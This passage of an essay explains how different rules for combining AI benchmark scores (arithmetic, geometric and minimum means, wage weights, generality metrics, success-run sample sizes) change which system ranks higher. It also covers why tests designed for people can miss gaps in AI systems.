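| Families with a score of at least 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, lets strength in one family fully make up for weakness in another. A is 0.16 ahead of B in eight families and 0.64 behind in two, so their averages are equal. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, allows only partial compensation. Doubling a score from 0.1 to 0.2 helps as much as doubling one from 0.4 to 0.8, and a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum is just the lowest of the ten scores, so strength in other families doesn't raise it.

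If a test counts the families in which a system passes, the winner depends on the pass mark. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that has the same problem. The scale has five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. A tester who counted 0.7 as mastery would rank B above A, while one who required 0.8 would rank A above B.

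*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that many sets of AI benchmarks use the arithmetic mean by default. It finds that the easiest way to climb such a ranking is to train on the tests with the most to gain until the total gain closes the gap to the leader. If a rival of A averaged 0.78, A's developer could match it by reaching perfect scores in four of the strong families, without improving the weak ones. That would raise A's geometric mean only from 0.58 to 0.60.

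A tester can also combine arithmetic and geometric means. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can invent better machine-learning methods, takes an arithmetic mean of the results within each setting and a geometric mean across settings. A method that fails in one setting therefore can't make up for it in another. A test of office work could likewise average the results for similar jobs within a family, then penalise uneven results across families.

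### Who would want which rule

An employer filling a post in accounts needs only the score for accounts, not any of these totals. But the owner of a small office who wants one system for whatever comes up should look at the minimum score, because somebody else will have to do the work the system can't.

A forecaster who wants to know how much paid work AI could take over should weight each family by its share of wages. If A's weak families account for 5% of wages, its score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. A beats B whenever those families account for less than 20%. A geometric mean with the same 5% share still gives A 0.81, so penalising gaps has little effect if the weak families make up a small share of wages.

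Wages also respond to AI. If competition from A halved wages in its eight strong families, the weak ones would account for 9.5% of the total instead of 5%, and A's score would fall to 0.82 even though A hadn't changed. The forecaster should therefore use wages from a fixed date before the system came into use.

A regulator deciding where a system may be used has more reason to set a separate pass mark for each kind of work. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example of a law firm whose lawyers review research memos drafted by AI. Serious defects remain in 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses and 18 of 200 about reasonable notice. If nine requests in ten concerned termination clauses, the overall rate would be 1.35%. The firm tolerates 3%, so it might approve the system for both uses, even though the rate for reasonable notice is 9%. Reynolds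 also treats a citation that nobody can trace as a "red line", a failure that good work elsewhere cannot offset.

A steady average is also weak evidence that performance on individual questions is stable. Reynolds describes an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Average scores typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

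A regulator worried about misuse would need yet another rule, based on the system's highest score, because a system that could help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous if it does payroll badly.

A's developer would prefer wage weights, and B's would prefer the geometric mean. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI also determines when a company can say AGI has arrived, and that claim can affect the company's value and bring regulation into force. Testers should therefore publish the scoring rule before anybody sees the scores.

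### How finely to divide occupations

Even a score that gives every occupation equal weight depends on how someone chose to divide work into occupations. According to Hernández-Orallo, O\*NET has more than 1,000 occupational titles in 23 major groups, while ESCO, the European Union's classification, has about 3,000 occupations.

Suppose a new classification splits each of A's strong families into five occupations and leaves the weak ones whole. A then has 40 strong occupations and two weak ones. If the scores stay the same within each family, its arithmetic mean rises from 0.74 to 0.86. If the classification instead splits each weak family into four and leaves the strong ones whole, A's mean falls to 0.50, while B scores 0.74 in both cases.

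Weighting occupations by wages largely avoids this problem, since splitting an occupation also splits its wages. But a test can use wages to choose its occupations and still count them equally, as GDPval does by including five public tasks for each.

The minimum score is a stricter test when work is divided more finely. A family score of 0.9 might come from ten equally common occupations, nine of which the system does perfectly and one of which it can't do at all. If those occupations are scored separately, the minimum is zero. With enough occupations, almost any worker or system would score close to zero on at least one.

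Majumdar (2026) proves in *The Relativity of AGI* that the lowest average anyone can produce by choosing the weights equals the system's score on its worst task. A's average could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the weights. The minimum is therefore the right rule for someone who has no idea which work will matter and wants a guarantee. Majumdar nevertheless rejects it as a definition of generality, because adding one sufficiently hard task would determine the result.

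One of Majumdar's alternatives is the level that a system reaches on a stated share of tasks. This allows a few failures, but the score can change abruptly when the required share changes. A scores 0.9 if the tester requires 80% of families, but only 0.1 if the tester requires 90%. B scores 0.74 in both cases. Any such rule depends on the mix of tasks, since a system that fails some tasks will fail the test if the tester gives those tasks enough weight.

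### Equal weights for ten abilities

The best-known equal weighting covers mental abilities rather than jobs. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a leading theory of human intelligence to divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each area counts for 10% of the score "to prioritize breadth", and a score of 100% means AGI.

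In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. They acknowledge that a simple total can mislead, since a system could score 90% with no ability to store memories. They recommend publishing the whole capability profile, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues for giving more weight to the abilities that support many others, because equal weights ignore how abilities depend on each other.

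Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but replaces the average with a family of means:

Mₚ = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s stands for each score, and p sets how far high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean, which penalises gaps more heavily. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the minimum. Fourati considers the minimum impractical because progress outside the weakest area would leave the score unchanged. The proposed measure instead averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score to 24%, from the 58% that Fourati uses for the ordinary average. In the ten-family example, B would keep its 0.74 and A would get about 0.57.

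GPT-5's score falls partly because of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one hundredth of full marks instead would more than double the score, to about 39%, even though nobody can measure the difference between those two levels of memory.

Fourati also notes that the new scores are closer to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24%, for example, is near the 18% that a version of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. But the similarity is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things and harder puzzles would have produced a lower score.

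The choice of mean doesn't affect when a system becomes AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. A system can average 100% only by getting full marks in every area, so it would also score 100% under every other mean. The dispute is about how close today's systems are to AGI. With a lower threshold of, say, 90%, the choice of mean could affect when a system qualifies, because high scores in some areas could make up for low scores in others.

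### Separating generality from capability

All these rules mix how much a system can do with how evenly it can do it. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure the two separately by accounting for difficulty. They call a system fully general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty, so a system that can do all simple tasks but nothing harder is fully general without being very capable.

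The calculation starts with a curve showing the share of tasks, ψ(h), that the system completes at each difficulty h. Its capability, C, is the area under the curve. Its spread, S, measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, in which the system succeeds at everything up to some point and nothing beyond it:

S = √(2M − C²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S, so a perfect step has a spread of zero and infinite generality.

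Suppose the jobs in each of the ten families are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10, and within a family each system does every job up to some level and none above it. B reaches 7.4 in every family. A reaches 9 in eight families and 1 in the other two, so it does all jobs up to difficulty 1, 80% of those between 1 and 9, and none above 9.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, C | 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 | 7.4 |
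| M | 0.5 + 0.8 × 40 = 32.5 | 27.38 |
| Spread, S | √(65 − 54.76) = 3.2 | 0 |
| Generality, 1/S | 0.31 | Infinite |

The two systems are equally capable, but only B is fully general. A loses generality because it fails jobs that are much easier than others it can do.

Real systems can show the same pattern. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs could continue a series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that fitted their method but missed easier ones that didn't.

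The measure depends on a good scale of difficulty. When the researchers applied it to 419 programs that identify species of iris, changing the scale changed which program ranked as the most general. In a test of office work, A could fail nearly all the jobs in its two weak families and still count as general if those families contained only the hardest jobs. A tester should check for this by including easy jobs from every family.

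### Fifty-nine jobs in a row

Nobody can test a system on every job, so the tester has to choose a sample. Drawing jobs at random prevents the tester from favouring the work that AI does well, but the method of drawing also determines how much each kind of job counts. If the tester draws workers at random from the national payroll, common jobs come up often. If the tester draws titles at random from a list of occupations, a rare job is as likely to come up as a common one, so the result again depends on how finely the list divides occupations.

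As in Ng's test, the tester should also keep the jobs secret. Hernández-Orallo describes "sandbox" evaluation, in which developers train in a practice environment and see the actual tasks only after training. The tester needs to draw new jobs for every test, since developers can train on jobs from the last one.

If a system passes every job in the sample, the number of jobs needed is

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(pass rate)

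where ln is the natural logarithm. Jose (2023) explains this formula, which is common in quality control. For 95% confidence that a system passes more than 95% of jobs, it gives 58.4, so the system must pass 59 in a row. A system that passed exactly 95% of jobs would manage this only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59).

Even a system that passes 98% of jobs has only about a 30% chance of passing 59 in a row. The tester could allow one failure, but would then need 93 jobs for the same confidence. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) also specifies that the trials must be independent. Fifty-nine jobs from one company wouldn't be independent, because a system that had learned to use the company's software could benefit in all of them.

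A system can pass all 59 tests and still have a serious gap. Suppose it can do every office job except those in one family, which employs 4% of office workers. It passes 96% of jobs, so it meets the claim of more than 95%, and it has a 9% chance of passing all 59 tests. A tester who wants the same confidence about every family needs 59 passes in each of the ten families, or 590 in all.

### What tests made for people leave out

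Passing a job also has to mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, objects that test designers usually want to distinguish between people, so they leave out what nearly everyone can do. An employer can assume that a person who passes a bookkeeping exam will recognise an absurd total and say when they don't know something, but can't assume the same of an AI system just because it passes.

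Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was writing about systems of GPT-3's generation. One example is a program that could answer an exam question about melting iron but might fail when asked whether anyone could fold a watermelon. Current models handle questions about everyday things far better, but the mismatch remains. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested were excellent at mathematics but miscounted steaming coffee mugs.

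Like people, AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Reynolds cites a study of 591 models on 12 tests that found a strong common factor behind the scores. But the pattern may not be stable. Reynolds also cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once newer reasoning models arrived. A tester therefore can't safely infer an untested ability from a tested one.

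Davis's objection is strongest against totals built from human ability tests. No scoring rule gives weight to an ability that the test leaves out, so Fourati's mean can't penalise a gap there. Even the minimum guarantees only that a system has no serious weakness among the abilities tested. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet the objection by including many things that people find easy, such as recalling a story or reacting to a signal, but they still had to think of each one in advance.

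Ranking systems against people can also exaggerate small shortfalls. Suppose nearly everyone reads invoice numbers correctly 99.9% of the time. A system that reads them correctly 99% of the time would rank below almost everyone, although it might be good enough for many offices. Hernández-Orallo warns that when testers convert scores to human percentiles, the influence of each test depends on how much people differ on it. Taking the geometric mean or minimum of those percentiles could make this small shortfall dominate the result.

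Wage-weighted scores suffer least from this objection if they come from whole jobs, because the work requires abilities that nobody thought to list. A clerk who can't tell that two letters come from the same customer will make mistakes in the accounts, whether or not the test lists "recognising customers". The objection applies in full if the scores come from vocational exams.

Testing whole jobs doesn't solve the problem of rare but disastrous errors, which Davis thinks may escape controlled testing. A system could work 59 good shifts and on the sixtieth pay a supplier a thousand times the right amount. To be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than one shift in a thousand, a tester would need 2,995 shifts without a single such error. It would take much less work to misplace the decimal point in some invoices and see which of them the system pays.
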